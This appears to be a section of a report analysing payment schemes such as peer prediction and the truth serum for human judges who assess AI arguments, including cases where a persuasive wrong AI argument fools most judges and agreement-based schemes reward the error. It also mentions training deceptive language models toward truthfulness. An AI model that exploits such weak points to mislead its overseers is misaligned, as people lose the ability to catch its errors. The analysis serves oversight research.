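The proof that honesty pays needs strong assumptions. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists a very large group, shared starting beliefs, and impressions that are independent once the true state is fixed. Judges who have all read the same AI's argument don't fit the last assumption well, because the argument can push them all the same way. A theorist could count the argument's persuasiveness as part of the true state, but then judges could earn money for reporting how persuasive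 it was.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviewed more than 25 of these methods and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. One reason is that most of them are too complicated to explain to participants. The truth serum has had some encouraging results. It was the other scheme that clearly improved performance in Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of surveys that ask people what they would choose or pay, cites work by Weaver and Prelec (2013) suggesting that the truth serum worked better than asking people to swear an oath of honesty. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used truth-telling incentives to ask about questionable research practices. People filling in such surveys usually know their own conduct or tastes, so the main problem is getting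 them to be honest, whereas a judge who believes the argument for the gold watch is already being honest.

### What if the argument fools six judges in ten?

Suppose 60% of judges believe the gold watch is the right answer about Si Pond and 40% believe it is the Kudos Room. The watch is wrong, but larger panels are more likely to choose it. A panel of five would do so 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. A bonus for matching the larger panel's majority would therefore nearly always reward the wrong answer.

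The table shows what judges on each side would earn on average if they reported honestly. For peer prediction, it assumes the experimenter expects judges to be right 80% of the time, as they might be on other questions.

| Scheme | Gold watch (wrong) | Kudos Room (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents for matching the answer key | 0 cents | 50 cents |
| 50 cents for matching another judge | 30 cents | 20 cents |
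| Miller and colleagues' peer prediction | −0.99 bits | −1.21 bits |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh, $1 at stake | +10 cents | −10 cents |
| Truth serum, if each side expects 70% to agree with it | +0.27 bits | −0.07 bits |
| Truth serum, if the Kudos Room side expects most judges to be fooled | −0.34 bits | +0.77 bits |

In four of the five schemes without an answer key, the judges who fell for the argument earn more. Only the truth serum can reverse this, and only if the other judges know they are in the minority. In the last row, judges who chose the watch expect 80% of people to agree with them, and judges who chose the Kudos Room expect 70% to choose the watch. More judges then choose the Kudos Room than the group predicted, by a wide margin. This could happen if some judges noticed that the quotations leave out the banquet and realised that most people would miss it. If they assumed that everyone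 else had noticed too, the judges who chose the watch would still earn more.

The truth serum also can't help if nobody sees through the argument. If all the judges choose the watch but predict that only 80% will, the watch is still surprisingly common, and each judge scores 0.32 bits for choosing it. How much of that score they keep depends on the weight given to the penalty for wrong predictions. At full weight in Prelec's formula, the penalty cancels the score exactly. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the truth serum to language models, describes a similar case in which a group's answers had converged on one option but its predictions hadn't, so the group earned a generous score instead of zero.

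Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that judges who try are right at least half the time. Their scheme needs this assumption because it pays two judges who are right 20% of the time as much as two who are right 80% of the time. In Wen and colleagues' worst reading condition, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time. If half the answers they judged were correct, two such judges would each earn an average of about 1.4 cents for each dollar at stake. A better judge, right 58.5% of the time, would lose an average of about 1.4 cents per dollar if she were paired with one of them.

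### Shortcuts that every judge can see

Judges can also agree without knowing whether the answer is right. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) points out that people marking an essay can see its length and formatting at a glance. Two markers who grade by length will agree, and an experimenter who sees only their grades can't tell that they haven't read the essay.

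If judges all accept an AI's argument whenever it is longer than average, they always agree with each other and accept half of the arguments. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme then pays them 50 cents for each dollar at stake. Careful judges who are right 80% of the time earn 18 cents and have to do the reading. Judges might favor length without planning to, since those in Parrish and colleagues' single-turn debates were already drawn to longer arguments. Copying a popular chatbot's verdict would work equally well.

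This can happen even when judges read every word and report honestly. Suppose half of an AI's arguments are polished and convince 90% of judges, the other half are clumsy and convince 30%, and polish has nothing to do with truth. The judges will still agree more often than they would by chance, because they react to the polish in the same way. They earn 18 cents on average, the same as judges who are right 80% of the time, although their verdicts are no more accurate than coin tosses.

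Gao and colleagues prove that if a payment scheme uses only the judges' reports, and the experimenter doesn't know in advance how those reports should be related, there are always situations in which judges earn more by reporting a useless signal that takes little effort to observe. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof that honest effort pays best doesn't conflict with this result because it assumes that each judge can observe only one thing about each question.

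Experiments on whether people exploit these schemes have had mixed results. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2016) reports the first controlled online test of peer prediction, in which the same people played a game repeatedly and colluded on answers that contained no information. The paper also cites three other studies in which people told the truth.

Peer prediction has done better in some recent tests on AI systems. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used it to train deceptive language models to be more accurate. Training with a 0.135-billion-parameter model as the overseer worked better than rewarding answers that a 7-billion-parameter judge model rated highly. When the overseer was much weaker than the model under review, peer-prediction scores also identified honest models better than a judge model's ratings did. This setup is close to the problem of supervising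 a stronger AI, but the results don't show how people would respond to such payments. AI overseers may also share errors. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) notes that AI evaluators can be biased when they have the same design or training data as the models they assess.

### A few real checks may be better than agreement

If a trusted expert can check some of the verdicts, the experimenter could pay judges for matching the expert on those questions and use peer prediction on the rest. Gao and colleagues compared this with a simpler scheme that pays a fixed sum for each unchecked question. They proved that, for all the peer-prediction methods they examined, the simpler scheme needs no more checks than the combined one and gives judges a stronger reason to be honest.

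Suppose a right verdict earns $1 when the expert checks it, careful reading costs the judge 10 cents, and reading raises her accuracy from 50% to 80%. If unchecked questions pay a fixed sum, reading pays better when the expert checks more than a third of the questions. Suppose instead that unchecked questions use Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme with $1 at stake, and the other judges all accept the longer argument. A judge who reads instead of joining them loses an average of 50 cents on every unchecked question, so reading pays better only if the expert checks more than 75% of the questions. Even if all the judges agreed to start reading carefully together, they would earn less unless the expert checked at least 68%.

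The proof counts only the number of checks, not the amount paid to judges, which suits a class where students earn marks rather than money. Two of the researchers had used the simple scheme for three years in a large class where students graded each other's work, and reported that it worked well.

Arranging judges in layers also reduces how many of them trusted people need to check. In a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues (2015), trusted people check the top layer, and judges in each lower layer earn money for agreeing with judges above them. Judges in the second layer have a reason to be careful because they expect the judges above them to be careful. But if a persuasive argument fools most of the top layer, judges in the second layer earn more by making the same mistake.

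### Waiting for the truth

The right answer to some questions becomes known later, when a forecast comes true or fails, a program crashes, or an experiment tests the AI's claim about chemistry. The experimenter can record the judge's verdict now and pay the bonus once the answer is known. This avoids rewarding judges for a shared error, because the bonus depends only on the correct answer, but it has several drawbacks.

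Judges value late and uncertain money less. Suppose a judge values a dollar in a year's time at 70 cents today, and only one question in five ever gets a clear answer. The experimenter must then promise her 50 cents / (0.7 × 0.2), or about $3.57, to match the incentive of an immediate 50-cent bonus. She also has to trust that the experimenter will still be around to pay. Miller and colleagues note that outcomes may come too late to motivate people. Participants in Gamba and colleagues' study waited three or four weeks for their money, which is probably manageable, but a crowdworker may not do careful work today for a payment next year.

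A market in which judges could sell their claims early would shorten the wait. But the price would depend on what the buyers believed, so a judge who sold early would again earn money for agreeing with other people.

The experimenter could also pay experts to settle a random sample of questions. If settling one question takes an expert a week and costs $5,000, settling one in fifty adds $100 to the cost of every question judged, far more than any bonus in these experiments. Experts can also fall for the AI's argument, as Recchia and colleagues' freelancers sometimes did, so an expert should preferably answer the question before seeing what the AI said.

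A judge's verdict can also prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. Miller and colleagues give the example of an admissions committee member who vetoes a student, so nobody finds out how well he would have done. If a judge rejects an AI's design for a bridge, nobody will build it and learn whether it would have stood. If the company pays only for verdicts that events confirm, a judge can't earn anything by rejecting a bad design, but if it pays for every rejection that events don't contradict, she can earn the bonus by rejecting everything. The company could test a random sample of the rejected designs, but it may not want to test those that judges rejected as dangerous.
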